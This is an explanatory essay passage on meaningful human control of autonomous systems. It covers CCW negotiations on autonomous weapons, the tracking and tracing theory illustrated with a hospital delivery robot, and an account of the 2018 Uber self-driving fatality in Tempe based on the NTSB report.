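Much of the disagreement is about whether existing law gives a commander enough guidance. In the valley example, the law forbids her to attack indiscriminately but does not specify whether she should set the timer to 30 minutes or six hours. The December text contains no figures either, and figures that suited a valley would make little sense at sea. A treaty based on that text would oblige her army to set some limit and be able to justify it. This would be a modest gain over present law, and a larger one if the treaty also included the ICRC's ban on targeting people, which is definite where the general rules leave room for argument.

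The other difficulty is participation. The CCW works by consensus, so any of its members can block a treaty. States that want one could negotiate a stricter treaty elsewhere, but it would bind only the states that joined, and major military powers might stay away. India, South Korea and South Africa warned against splitting the work between several forums.

### Two more years of talks

The CCW's members held their five-yearly review conference in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026. Before the meeting, campaigners asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol (Human Rights Watch, *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat*, 2026). The UN Secretary-General had wanted states to finish a binding treaty by the end of 2026.

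Early on 21 November the conference gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal status. Members agreed on "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate". The mandate therefore allows for a binding protocol but does not guarantee one. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding instrument was still open, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and noted that 163 states had called for negotiations in a General Assembly committee the month before.

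The new mandate is a step forward because the group previously had only to list possible elements of an instrument and now has to produce one. But the members still decide by consensus, and neither the United States nor Russia has said it would accept binding rules. Unless one of them changes its mind, a non-binding document is more likely. It could still influence what armies buy and how they train, though an army that ignored it would not break any new law.

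### Testing compliance at home and from abroad

A state can test the limits on its own weapons fairly directly. For the munition in the example, engineers would check that the timer ends the flight after 30 minutes even if the main computer crashes, and that the munition stays inside its area when someone jams or falsifies its satellite signals. Like the drone near an exclusion zone, the munition has to turn back well before the boundary.

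Mistaken targets are harder to test for. If engineers show the munition 300 civilian lorries and it mistakes none of them for a radar, they can be 95% confident that its error rate for such lorries is below 1%. The result applies only to the kinds of lorry, weather and landscape in the test. An enemy will also try to mislead the sensors with decoys and camouflage, which makes mistaken targets a security problem as well as a safety one.

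Testing human control means testing the people who exercise it. An army could run exercises in which the munition sometimes dives towards a truck parked next to a bus, and count how often operators stop it in time. Some runs should include a jammed link or a false picture, and the operators should not know which, because an exercise in which they expect every alarm would make them look better than they are. The December text recommended testing with "realistic simulations" of operational conditions. By September a draft had dropped the word "realistic", and at least one delegation asked for it back.

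Test results also go out of date. An update to the munition's recognition software could change its error rate, so the army would have to repeat the lorry test. The December text would have required states to review any modification that significantly affected how a weapon chooses its targets. The United States says the group ran out of time to agree on when and how states should conduct these reviews.

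Foreign governments can check much less. Experts can measure a captured munition's battery and warhead and see whether it has a radio link. But they may be unable to tell what area and time limit the commander set, or whether an operator saw the bus. The same munition could wait for an operator's approval on one mission and attack without it on the next. A log in its memory might provide the answers if it survives the explosion, but the state that owns the weapon could refuse to help read it, or could publish a false version of its own records.

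The drafts do little to solve this problem. Under the December text, states would review their own weapons and investigate their own incidents, and any exchange of review practices would be voluntary. Türkiye put on record that nothing in the final report should oblige a state to share source code or training data. Armies have good reasons for secrecy, since an enemy who knew how a munition recognises radars could learn to hide them. But without access to the code and data, outsiders have to rely on a state's own account for most of what matters about human control.

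The same secrecy makes it hard to know whether human control reduces harm. Public information often doesn't show how far people were involved in a particular attack, so researchers cannot compare civilian casualties with and without human control. *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, another post at the Lieber Institute, argues that the war in Ukraine has in effect ended the requirement for a person to approve every lethal strike, although commanders remain responsible. Even if that is an exaggeration, it is a reason to rely more on limits that work without an operator. The December text does not cap battery life or warhead size, although these would be the easiest such limits for outsiders to check, because they could measure both on a captured munition.

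## The philosophical account of meaningful human control and its engineering form

Diplomats at the United Nations could list measures for human control without agreeing on what makes control meaningful. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) had already pointed to this problem in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They argued that policymakers and designers had a principle but no detailed theory of what it meant, and so could not derive rules or design requirements from it. The two philosophers, both at Delft University of Technology, took their theory from an older debate about when people are responsible for their actions. They applied it first to weapons and then, more briefly, to self-driving cars.

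### When a person controls an action

Compatibilists think people can be responsible for actions that have ordinary causes, such as genes, upbringing and circumstances, while libertarians about free will think responsibility requires a special human power to escape those causes. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven start from the compatibilist view without trying to settle the dispute. If responsibility depended on a power that no machine could have, it would seem to vanish whenever people let a machine decide.

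The account starts from the theory of "guidance control" that John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza published in 1998. On this theory, a person controls an action when it comes from her own reasons-responsive mechanism. The mechanism is whatever process leads to the action, such as careful thought or panic.

A mechanism is reasons-responsive if, in a broad enough range of circumstances, it would lead the person to recognise strong reasons to act differently and to act on them. An agoraphobic woman who sees somebody in trouble in the street may fully accept that she ought to go out and help, but she lacks this kind of control if her phobia keeps her indoors anyway. The test concerns how the mechanism would work if the reasons were different, and does not require that the person could have changed the circumstances herself.

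The mechanism is her own if she has taken responsibility for it. She has to see that her decisions affect the world and that others may react to her morally because of them, and her evidence has to support both beliefs. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin meets this condition. She knew the coin was random when she chose to rely on it, so she can't blame it for the result. A victim of brainwashing doesn't meet the condition, even if she responds very well to reasons, because those reasons are somebody else's.

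### Tracking: responding to the right reasons

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this theory from minds to machines. Some philosophers hold that thinking can take place partly in tools, as when a navigator works out a course on a chart. On that view, an autonomous machine may be part of the process through which people act, and both conditions apply to the people and the machine together. Ownership is harder to extend to machines than responsiveness, because people live with their own minds all their lives, whereas a hospital may buy a machine whose workings nobody on its staff understands.

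Responsiveness becomes *tracking*, a condition that a system meets if it responds to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances. The word comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Suppose rain interrupts a tennis final that Federer is playing in, and the broadcaster shows last year's final, which he won. A fan watching on television sees him win match point and concludes that he is this year's champion. Play resumes later and Federer wins again. The fan's belief is true and he had good grounds for it, but he would have believed the same thing if Federer had lost. His belief does not track the result, so it is not knowledge.

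A machine has to track both the facts and the reasons people have for wanting it to act on them. For a delivery robot in a hospital corridor, this might mean:

- If an emergency bed were approaching, the robot would clear the way.
- If no emergency bed were approaching, it would carry on.
- If the hospital decided that wheelchairs should also have priority, it would clear the way for them too.

These statements are about what would happen, so a good record is not enough. For example, the classifier that told bears from dogs by the snow in the background did not track the animals, however many photographs it got right. Systems that are right only with some probability can still meet the condition, but the theory includes no threshold for reliability, so somebody has to choose one.

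### Tracing: finding a person who understands

Ownership becomes *tracing*. Philosophers already trace responsibility back in time. A drunk driver may be unable to control her car when she crashes, but she is responsible because she chose to drink when she knew she would drive. If she lost control because someone secretly drugged her tea, that person is responsible instead.

Responsibility for what a complex machine does can be traced through many people. Modern airliners have systems that steer them away from collisions, and pilots normally defer to these systems when they have only a split second to react. A pilot should make sure beforehand that the cockpit will let her do what she ought to do. She cannot inspect everything herself, so she relies on engineers, inspectors and mechanics, and if one of them was careless, that person may be responsible for an accident. Designers must not make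 the pilot's check impossible or unduly difficult.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven therefore require that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands, or is in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand, or be in a position to understand, that others may legitimately hold him or her to account for those effects.

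### A robot that meets one condition and fails the other

Suppose a hospital buys a robot to carry drugs, meals and linen between wards. On the flat ward corridors it meets the tracking condition, because it makes way for emergency beds, slows down near people with walking frames and delivers urgent drugs before linen. When the pharmacists change the priorities, the robot follows the new ones.

The robot still fails the tracing condition, because nobody both understands its limits and accepts responsibility for its use. The manufacturer's engineers know that its brakes are too weak for slopes, but they left this out of the manual and regard the choice of route as the hospital's business. The hospital's logistics manager knows that she will have to answer for the robot, but she believes it can stop anywhere. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same pattern in an army, where the programmers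 know a weapon's limits but think its use is the commanders' responsibility, while the commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon.

Nothing goes wrong until the manager sends the robot down a ramp to a new wing. Suppose the robot travels at 1.5 metres per second, starts to brake 1 metre before it reaches a person and slows down at 1.5 m/s². On a flat floor it needs this distance to stop:

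*distance* = *v*²/2*a* = 1.5²/(2 × 1.5) = 0.75 metres

On a ramp that drops 1 metre in every 12, gravity cancels about 0.8 m/s² of the braking and leaves 0.7 m/s². The stopping distance grows to 1.6 metres, so the robot hits the person at about 0.9 metres per second and fails the tracking condition as well.

The robot failed the tracing condition from its first day, even though it had hurt nobody. The hospital could have fixed this by teaching the manager how slopes affect the robot's braking. The manufacturer could also have limited the robot to 1 metre per second, which would let it stop within about 0.7 metres on this ramp. The limit would protect people there even if the manager never learned about the brakes, but she would still need to know about steeper ramps.

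The case is harder to judge if the manual warns about slopes on page 90 and the manager has not read that page. She is then arguably "in a position to understand" the limit, which is all the definition requires. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven seem to want more, since they refuse to assume that commanders can assess a weapon properly just because official procedures tell them to.

### Near and distant reasons

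Some of the people whose reasons matter will never see the robot. A nurse wants a particular drug on her ward now. The logistics manager wants urgent drugs to go before linen. The hospital's board wants emergencies to come first everywhere, and the public expects the hospital to keep patients safe and their prescriptions private.

Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, describes a scale that Mecacci and Santoni de Sio developed for automated driving, which orders such reasons by their distance from the machine. Proximal reasons, the nearest, are about how a system carries out a strategy, and a driver's reasons are usually proximal. Distal reasons, which are further away, are about why the system follows that strategy at all, and they include a society's values and norms.

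Near reasons can change from minute to minute and usually affect a machine through its controls. Distant reasons change more slowly and affect it through design, training and regulation. A machine can respond well to one kind and badly to the other. If the robot obeys whoever pressed its button last, it responds to each nurse's near reasons, but a nurse who marks her sandwich as urgent will delay another person's antibiotics. A designer who wants the board's priorities to come first has to build them in, for example by letting only the pharmacy mark a delivery as urgent.

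### Control with nobody at the controls

Even if nobody is watching the robot at three in the morning, it can still clear the way for an emergency bed, because the board and the designers decided beforehand that it should. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that people can control a machine from a distance in both space and time. The system does not always have to follow its operator's reasons, as long as it responds well enough to the relevant reasons of someone else in the chain, such as a designer or a legislator.

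This puts Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven between two camps in the debate on weapons. Peter Asaro and others hold that a person must decide on each attack shortly before it begins. Roorda argues that commanders keep enough control if they follow NATO's targeting procedures before launch. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that control before launch can be enough in principle, but they doubt that current procedures ensure it. Among other things, a commander would have to judge how accurate the weapon is, whether it can comply with the law in that particular place, whether her staff could switch it off at once and whether the enemy could tamper with its software. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also held that the robots of 2018 would not be under meaningful human control if allowed to start attacks unsupervised in an unstructured environment.

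Liu and Xu (2025) review the later literature in *Human-controllable AI* and take a stricter line. They would let AI decide alone in low-risk routine work but want a person to make the final decision when the risk is high, as in robotic surgery or the use of autonomous weapons. A final decision adds little protection if the person lacks the time, knowledge or skill that McDermid requires for an override. The stricter rule makes most sense where situations vary too much for anyone to settle them in advance, so it suits a battlefield better than a hospital corridor at night, where conditions vary much less.

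Designers can also simplify the surroundings. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest giving automated cars a separate lane if they cannot deal safely with cyclists and pedestrians. Similarly, a hospital could give its robot a service corridor that patients never enter. The robot would no longer encounter the situations in which it fails, even though it would be no better at noticing patients. Here, meaningful human control and inherently safe design lead to the same measure.

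### Four properties for designers

Tracking and tracing are still too abstract for an engineer to build or test. In *Meaningful human control* (2021), Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues derived from them four properties that are more practical. The team of thirteen, which included van den Hoven, came from engineering, computer science, philosophy, ethnography and design. They developed the properties by brainstorming and sorting ideas, and illustrated them with automated cars and with software that scores job applicants' video interviews. They let each field choose its own measurements. The table shows how a designer and an evaluator might apply the properties to the hospital robot.

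| Property | What the designer produces | What an evaluator could check |
|---|---|---|
| A morally bounded domain of use | A list of permitted places, tasks and loads, the reason for each limit, and controls that enforce it | Whether the robot refuses to enter the ramp; whether patients and staff think a limit is missing |
| Compatible representations of the task and of each other | A display of the robot's next move; training on its limits; a tested model of how people move | How often staff correctly predict what the robot will do |
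| Ability and authority to match responsibility | A list of who may stop, redirect or overrule the robot, with the tools and training to do so | Whether each person on the list can do it in time |
| Explicit links from actions to aware people | Records of design decisions, names of those who made them, and a log of the robot's actions | Whether a sample of actions leads back to people who knew what they were deciding |

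The first property extends the operational design domain, which covers where a system *can* work, to where it *ought* to work. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues use the example of a hammer, which can injure a person as well as drive a nail. People know from common sense which use is acceptable, but common sense is a poorer guide to complex systems. The hospital robot can enter a room where a doctor is telling a family that a patient has died, but it ought to stay outside. Designers can look for such limits by studying earlier cases and holding interviews and workshops with the people affected.

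Those people may disagree. An employer may want interview software to handle more applicants, while the applicants want a say in how they present themselves. Some limits are much easier to enforce than others. A digital boundary can keep the robot off the ramp, but a map doesn't show which rooms have grieving people in them. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues expect moral limits to remain blurred, so they want people, not the AI, to decide when the system may depart from them. People should also be free to decide that AI shouldn't be used for a task.

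The second property concerns the assumptions that people and machines make about each other. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues describe a dangerous mismatch in automated cars, where the driver assumes the car is in control while the car's software treats the driver as in control. Designers also have to choose how much the machine should represent. A car may need only a pedestrian's position and path, or also an estimate of the person's age and intentions. The hospital robot's designers face the same choice, because a child may run back into its path when an adult would not.

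For the third property, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues adopt an ordering from earlier work by Flemisch and colleagues:

*ability* ≥ *authority* ≥ *responsibility*

People should have authority only over tasks they can do, and responsibility only for tasks they have authority over. A car that alerts its driver only at the last second leaves the driver with authority but without the ability to use it. A manager who signs off a list of recommended applicants without assessing any of them is in a similar position. On the ramp, a robot moving at 1.5 metres per second covers 3 metres in two seconds. If a nurse needs three seconds to reach the stop button, the hospital should not make her responsible for stopping the robot. The hospital can instead slow the robot down, move the button or give the responsibility to whoever chose the route.

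The fourth property consists of two links. The *forward link* means that people who make a morally important decision about the system know at the time that they are responsible for it. The *backward link* means that an investigator can start from something the system did and readily find the human decisions behind it. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge that this may demand more than the original tracing condition, but they think nobody could inspect tracing otherwise. The backward link is hard to provide because many people and devices contribute to a single action. The forward link is harder to check, because a signature shows who approved a decision but not whether that person understood it.

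According to Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, a system that completely lacks any of the four properties is not under meaningful human control, but a system that has all four may still not be. Each property comes in degrees, and nobody has set a general standard for how much of each is enough. Evaluators can therefore use the list to find a missing property or to compare two versions of the robot, but they cannot yet use it to certify the robot.

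### Calvert's operational principles

Calvert proposes nine principles for applying meaningful human control in any field. Three of them restate tracking, tracing and the distinction between near and distant reasons. The other six tell designers and evaluators to:

- look at the whole system, including the organisations around the machine;
- use the idea of control both to design systems and to evaluate them in use;
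- keep updating the machine and the people who work with it;
- involve a broad range of stakeholders;
- make clear what the machine does and what the person does when they share control;
- build in redundancy, so that one failure does not lead to disaster.

Updating and redundancy add most to the earlier account. Calvert says redundancy was missing from the theory of meaningful human control. Safety engineers had long relied on it, for example in Hansson's chain of independent barriers. In the hospital, a remote supervisor could stop the robot if its own sensors failed.

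Updating takes two forms. Designers or regulators may decide on a change after an evaluation, or the staff and the machine may change as they learn from experience. Calvert expects both forms to improve control, but the second can also weaken it. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues mention drivers who speed when their cars help with the steering. A robot that keeps learning may also stop behaving as its manager learned to expect, leaving her understanding out of date.

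The principles come from a review of the literature and related ideas, not from trials on working systems. Calvert concedes that tracking is harder to capture in the framework than tracing, because designers have to define and validate the relevant reasons for each system. He also works at Delft, so his support does not independently confirm the account.

### Whose reasons count

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require a system to respond to the "relevant" human reasons but give no general rule for finding them. Their partial answer for automated cars is that the car should obey all traffic rules and follow some unwritten conventions of the road, but may ignore one driver's peculiar interpretation of them. In the hospital, the pharmacists may want a fast robot while patients on crutches want a slow one. Two evaluators who agree on every fact about the robot could still disagree about whether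 it is under meaningful human control if they disagree about which group should prevail.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this consequence. To decide which reasons are relevant is to decide which norms the system should follow, so people who disagree about norms will also disagree about control. This limits the account, which cannot settle a moral dispute in a hospital or at the United Nations. Liu and Xu report that meaningful human control still has no universally accepted definition, and this limitation is probably one reason. Involving more people, as Calvert advises, will bring in more reasons but will not rank them. The account is still useful because designers who apply it have to state their choice. If they write down that the robot keeps to 1 metre per second because patients on crutches use the corridor, the pharmacists can see the reason and contest it.

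### Actual and justified reasons

Suppose a commander knows that her weapon cannot comply with the laws of war, but uses it in an unlawful attack anyway to gain an advantage. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that the weapon meets both conditions, because it responds to the features of the battlefield that she cares about and serves her reasons, even though they are wrong, and she is clearly culpable. Yet elsewhere in the paper they agree with critics that current robots fail at tracking because they cannot follow the reasoning that international law requires. They judge the commander's weapon by her actual reasons, but current robots by the reasons that would justify an attack.

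Which reasons matter depends on the purpose of control. According to Veluwenkamp's *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (2022), one purpose is to avoid responsibility gaps. Actual reasons are enough for that, because the commander is plainly responsible, but they are not enough to protect people from harm. If a hospital manager knowingly buys a cheap robot that never gives way to emergency beds, the manager is clearly to blame, but that does not make the patient in the bed any safer.

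Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven reply that meaningful human control is necessary but not sufficient for a morally good system, and Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues say the same. The reply is consistent, but the public could easily take "under meaningful human control" as a promise that a machine will behave well. Evaluators should therefore state whether they tested the robot against what its owner wanted or what they ought to have wanted.

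### Whether tracing only assigns blame

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that tracing is more than a way to find a culprit after an accident, because it requires people who are able and motivated to prevent harm. The ramp example supports them. An evaluator who interviewed the engineers and the logistics manager could have discovered the misunderstanding before the robot hit anybody.

However, their formal definition is weaker than this answer. It requires a person who understands the system and knows that others may blame them, but that person need not have any power. If a hospital trained a junior technician thoroughly and told him he would be held responsible for the robot, but gave him no authority to stop it, he would satisfy the definition and be a scapegoat. The third property of Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues rules this out, and Calvert's version of the tracing condition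 also requires people who are able to act.

With that addition, tracing is a plausible way to prevent accidents. But neither Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues nor Calvert compares accident rates in systems with and without tracing, so its effect on harm is still unknown.

### Whether moral machines are harder to control

If a system has to respond to moral reasons, designers might try to give it moral judgement of its own. Van de Poel (2023) argues in *AI, Control and Unintended Consequences* that this could reduce human control over the system. One of his two reasons is that researchers were still very far from building artificial moral intelligence, partly because they did not fully understand human moral intelligence. This reason could become weaker as the technology improves.

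His second reason would still apply. AI systems adapt to their surroundings, and some of what they do depends on events that have not happened yet, so their designers cannot foresee all of it. Moral reasoning would not remove that uncertainty, and it would make the system more complex. Complex systems whose parts depend closely on one another are more vulnerable to unexpected events.

Van de Poel's argument does not defeat the tracking condition, because a machine can respond to moral reasons without reasoning morally. The mercury in a thermometer tracks the temperature without understanding it. A robot can likewise follow a fixed rule to clear the way for emergency beds. The rule puts a value into the robot, but people chose it and can test and change it. The argument is much stronger against a robot that works out for itself which patients deserve priority and keeps revising the answer.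 Van de Poel supports designing AI for human values, though he thinks this is not enough.

He proposes adding "meta-values", such as reversibility, transparency and accountability, which limit how a system may change over time. Designers would build them in as fixed constraints that the system could not unlearn. To make a system reversible, for instance, they could have it store earlier versions of itself, so that people can restore one if the system develops badly.

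Van de Poel also wants designers to leave people room to intervene, which can conflict with inherently safe design. Engineers often make a product safer by taking choices away from its users. Some chain saws, for example, run only while the user presses both the rear handle and a switch above it, which makes it much harder to cut off a hand by accident. Van de Poel accepts that restriction because the gain in safety outweighs the lost freedom. For AI systems he would often leave people more freedom, even if this allows some misuse, because nobody can correct an unforeseen problem if the designers have removed every means of doing so. A hospital that keeps earlier versions of its robot's software can undo a month of bad learning once somebody notices that the robot's behaviour has changed, though this will not reverse any injury the robot has already caused.

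## The 2018 Uber test-car death in Tempe

The invented case of the hospital robot on its ramp resembles a real one. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had designed the car's software not to brake hard in some emergencies and relied on the operator in the driver's seat to step in. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was streaming a television show on her phone.

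Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk. The car, a modified Volvo XC90, had been driving itself for 19 minutes on a route Uber had mapped beforehand.

### The last six seconds

The car was in the right-hand lane at about 44 mph, just under the 45 mph limit. It had cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The table is based on the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

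| Seconds before impact | Classification of Herzberg | Predicted path | Events |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 6 | – | – | Operator looks down |
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | Radar detects Herzberg |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary | Lidar detects her |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane | |
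| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Software plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Too late to steer around her; software holds back braking |
| About 1 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Operator looks up |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Alert sounds; software plans a gradual slowdown |
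| 0.02 | – | – | Operator turns the wheel at 39 mph |

Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. Herzberg died at the scene.

Uber's software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. Worse, it discarded her earlier positions whenever it reclassified her. A program needs at least two positions to work out where something is heading. For example, if a woman is 5 metres from the car's lane and was 6.4 metres from it a second ago, she will reach the lane in under four seconds. Without the earlier positions, the software kept returning to the prediction that Herzberg was standing still.

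When a classification lasted a little longer, the software also used a typical goal for that kind of object. For vehicles and bicycles, the goal was to follow their lane, so the software predicted that Herzberg would travel alongside the car. It had no such goal for pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could have predicted from her movement that she would cross, but only if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian.

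### Why the car did not brake hard

Uber's engineers worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently, so they programmed a one-second wait whenever only hard braking could prevent a collision. During that second, the software would check the danger and look for another path, or the operator would take over. The car did not alert her when the wait began. After the wait, if braking as hard as the software's limits allowed would prevent the collision, the software did so. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually.

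The limits allowed a deceleration of up to 7 m/s², increasing by no more than 5 m/s² each second. From a steady speed, the car would need 7/5 = 1.4 seconds to reach its full permitted braking, but only 1.2 seconds were left before impact. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that a car braking at once within these limits would still have hit Herzberg at 30 to 35 mph. The wait made the impact harder, but the software had already failed for more than four seconds to predict that she would cross.

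### The protections Uber had removed

| Before the crash | Protection lost | From December 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Software discarded past positions after a change of classification | A reliable estimate of Herzberg's path | Software keeps them |
| Software had no crossing goal for pedestrians away from crosswalks | Early recognition of people crossing there | Crossing is a possible goal |
| Software waited one second before hard braking | Up to a second of braking | No wait |
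| Software did not brake hard just to soften a crash | A slower impact | It does |
| Uber switched off Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking | A second system that could detect pedestrians | Both stay on |
| One operator sat in each car | A second person watching the road | Two operators |
| Supervisors rarely checked video of operators | Early discovery of phone use | A camera system alerts the operator and a supervisor |

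Uber switched off Volvo's systems only while its own software was driving. The two sets of radar used the same frequencies and might have misread each other's signals, and the brake module had no rule for choosing between two braking commands. After the crash, Uber moved its radars to another frequency and agreed with Volvo on which command should take priority.

Volvo simulated the crash with its systems on, in 20 variations of Herzberg's walk. The car missed her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result. The Uber car was also travelling at about 43 mph, the stated top speed for Volvo's pedestrian braking. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, staged the crash on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly.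 Volvo's braking would therefore probably have made the impact much milder, and might have prevented it.

With the automatic protections gone, the operator was the last safeguard, and Uber had weakened that safeguard too. Until autumn 2017, each car carried one person to watch the road and another to record unusual events on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to the driver. A new tablet had made recording simpler, and the company could run more cars with one person in each. General Motors' Cruise used two people per car, according to Fortune (2019).

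Vasquez looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving, and 23 times in roughly the last three minutes. Billeaud and Snow (2023) report in *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* that she told police Herzberg "came out of nowhere". But NTSB investigators found that nothing blocked her view. The car left a bend 3.9 seconds and 74 metres before the impact, and at full braking it could have stopped in about 21 metres. The NTSB estimates that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and react.

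### Why people are poor at watching machines

Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and Vasquez had completed it 73 times in autonomous mode. In her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation", the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why supervising such a reliable system is a bad job for a person. She pointed out that designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, and then expect people to watch the automation and take over when it fails. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) explains that an irony in Bainbridge's sense is a solution that makes a problem larger.

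Taking over is difficult because it requires an up-to-date picture of what the machine is doing. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build this picture. A driver who looks up one second before a collision has no time for this. Operators also lose practice at a task that a machine usually does for them.

Keeping watch is difficult because attention declines over time. In Norman Mackworth's experiments of the 1940s, volunteers watched a pointer on a dial for rare double jumps, and they missed more of the jumps after the first half hour. Citing such studies, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person can't keep watching for more than about half an hour when very little happens. *Ironies of automation* (2020), a blog post about her paper, applies this passage to self-driving cars. At the time of the crash,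 Uber's rules let operators drive for up to four and a half hours before a compulsory break.

More reliable software can make supervision worse. Suppose a car needs its operator to intervene once in 1,000 hours, and the operator misses one emergency in 20. The car then crashes once in 20,000 hours. Engineers improve the software so that the car needs help only once in 5,000 hours, but the operator relaxes and misses half of the emergencies. The car now crashes once in 10,000 hours, twice as often. These figures are invented, but the NTSB cites research showing that people detect failures less well in systems that rarely fail.

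Declining attention does not fully explain what Vasquez did. She had placed her phone in the console before the drive, and about 15 minutes after reaching the public road she looked down for 26.5 seconds. The NTSB acknowledges that her distraction was deliberate, but also calls it a typical effect of "automation complacency", the poor monitoring that often follows when a system seldom fails. Both explanations can be true, because someone who had to steer could hardly have watched a show for 39 minutes. Uber's occasional video checks had also caught 18 other operators breaking its phone rules in less than a year.

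Uber could have known about this weakness. Strauch (2017), who had retired from the NTSB, wrote the year before the crash that the issues Bainbridge raised were still unresolved. Streetsblog USA reports that Uber later admitted underestimating how hard the operators' job would be.

### Who answered for the death

In September 2020 prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment in July 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. If she completes it, a court may reduce the offence from a felony to a misdemeanour, according to Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*.

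Arizona's governor suspended Uber's testing eight days after the crash, and the company quickly settled with Herzberg's family. In May 2018 Uber closed its Tempe operation and laid Vasquez off. In March 2019 an Arizona county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against the company.

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares an operator who takes the blame for a machine she only partly controls to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The operator absorbs the blame and so protects the reputation of the technology. Elish posted the first version of the paper in April 2016, so she did not invent the idea to fit this case.

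One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and headlines blamed human error. But the control room had no direct display of the water level, and the indirect reading misled the operators. Another example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice had blocked its speed sensors, so the autopilot gave control back to pilots with little practice flying by hand. As a counterexample, Elish cites the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Months of inquiries had traced the fault to the manufacturer's software before the public heard about the overdoses.

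Much of the Tempe case fits the concept. Within days, the local police chief said Uber was probably not at fault and raised the possibility of charges against the driver. After the driver's guilty plea, Gizmodo treated the debate over blame as settled: "In this case, it's the human." The car had also behaved largely as Uber designed it to and recorded no sensor or system failures.

An objection is that Vasquez had far more control than the operators in Elish's other cases. The operators at Three Mile Island had misleading information, and the pilots faced confusing alarms, but Vasquez only had to look at the road. The law journal asks whether anyone could reasonably be expected to respond instantly, but an attentive driver would have had at least two seconds. Vasquez therefore deserved some of the blame.

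The concept is more convincing as a criticism of how people divided the blame. Vasquez was the only person to face a criminal court, although others had switched off the Volvo's automatic braking and removed the second operator. The NTSB, which determines causes rather than blame, named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight, Arizona's weak supervision, and Herzberg's crossing while impaired by drugs as contributing factors. Elish offers no rule for weighing such factors, and she addresses public perceptions of blame, not legal liability.

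### What design could have removed, and who had control

A car is dangerous because it is heavy and moves fast near people, and no designer can remove that hazard completely. Uber could have reduced it by testing at lower speeds. At 25 mph, a car has 31% of the kinetic energy it has at 45 mph, and on that road it could have stopped in about 7 metres instead of 22. Testing on a closed track would have removed the danger to the public, though developers eventually have to test in real traffic.

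Uber could also have removed the rule that discarded past positions. Like setting the asthma term in the pneumonia model to zero, this would have been inherently safe design against one known hazard. It would not have prevented other mistakes, so the car also needed a safe response to uncertain classifications. If an object's classification changes several times within a second or so, that is a good reason to slow down, even if the software can't identify the object.

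Nobody had meaningful control of the car in the last seconds before the crash. The car failed the tracking condition because it did not respond to a person in its path. Vasquez may have formally met the tracing condition, since she had three weeks of training and could override the software by braking or steering. But Uber had given her a task that people are known to do badly, and it rarely checked whether she was doing it.

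Uber's managers had more control than Vasquez did. They had months to decide how fast the cars would go, when they would brake and how many people would sit in them. Yet the company had no formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager. Its head of operations filled that role without any experience in safety management. People at Uber made these decisions and could have foreseen the danger, so the case is not a responsibility gap. Uber even trained its operators to expect people to cross away from crosswalks, but its software did not assign pedestrians the goal of doing so.

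### What Uber changed and what the board recommended

Uber resumed testing in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph. Besides the changes in the table, it set up a separate safety department and let braking force build up four times as fast. By the same rough calculation as before, immediate braking with this faster build-up would have cut the speed of the Tempe impact to a little over 20 mph.

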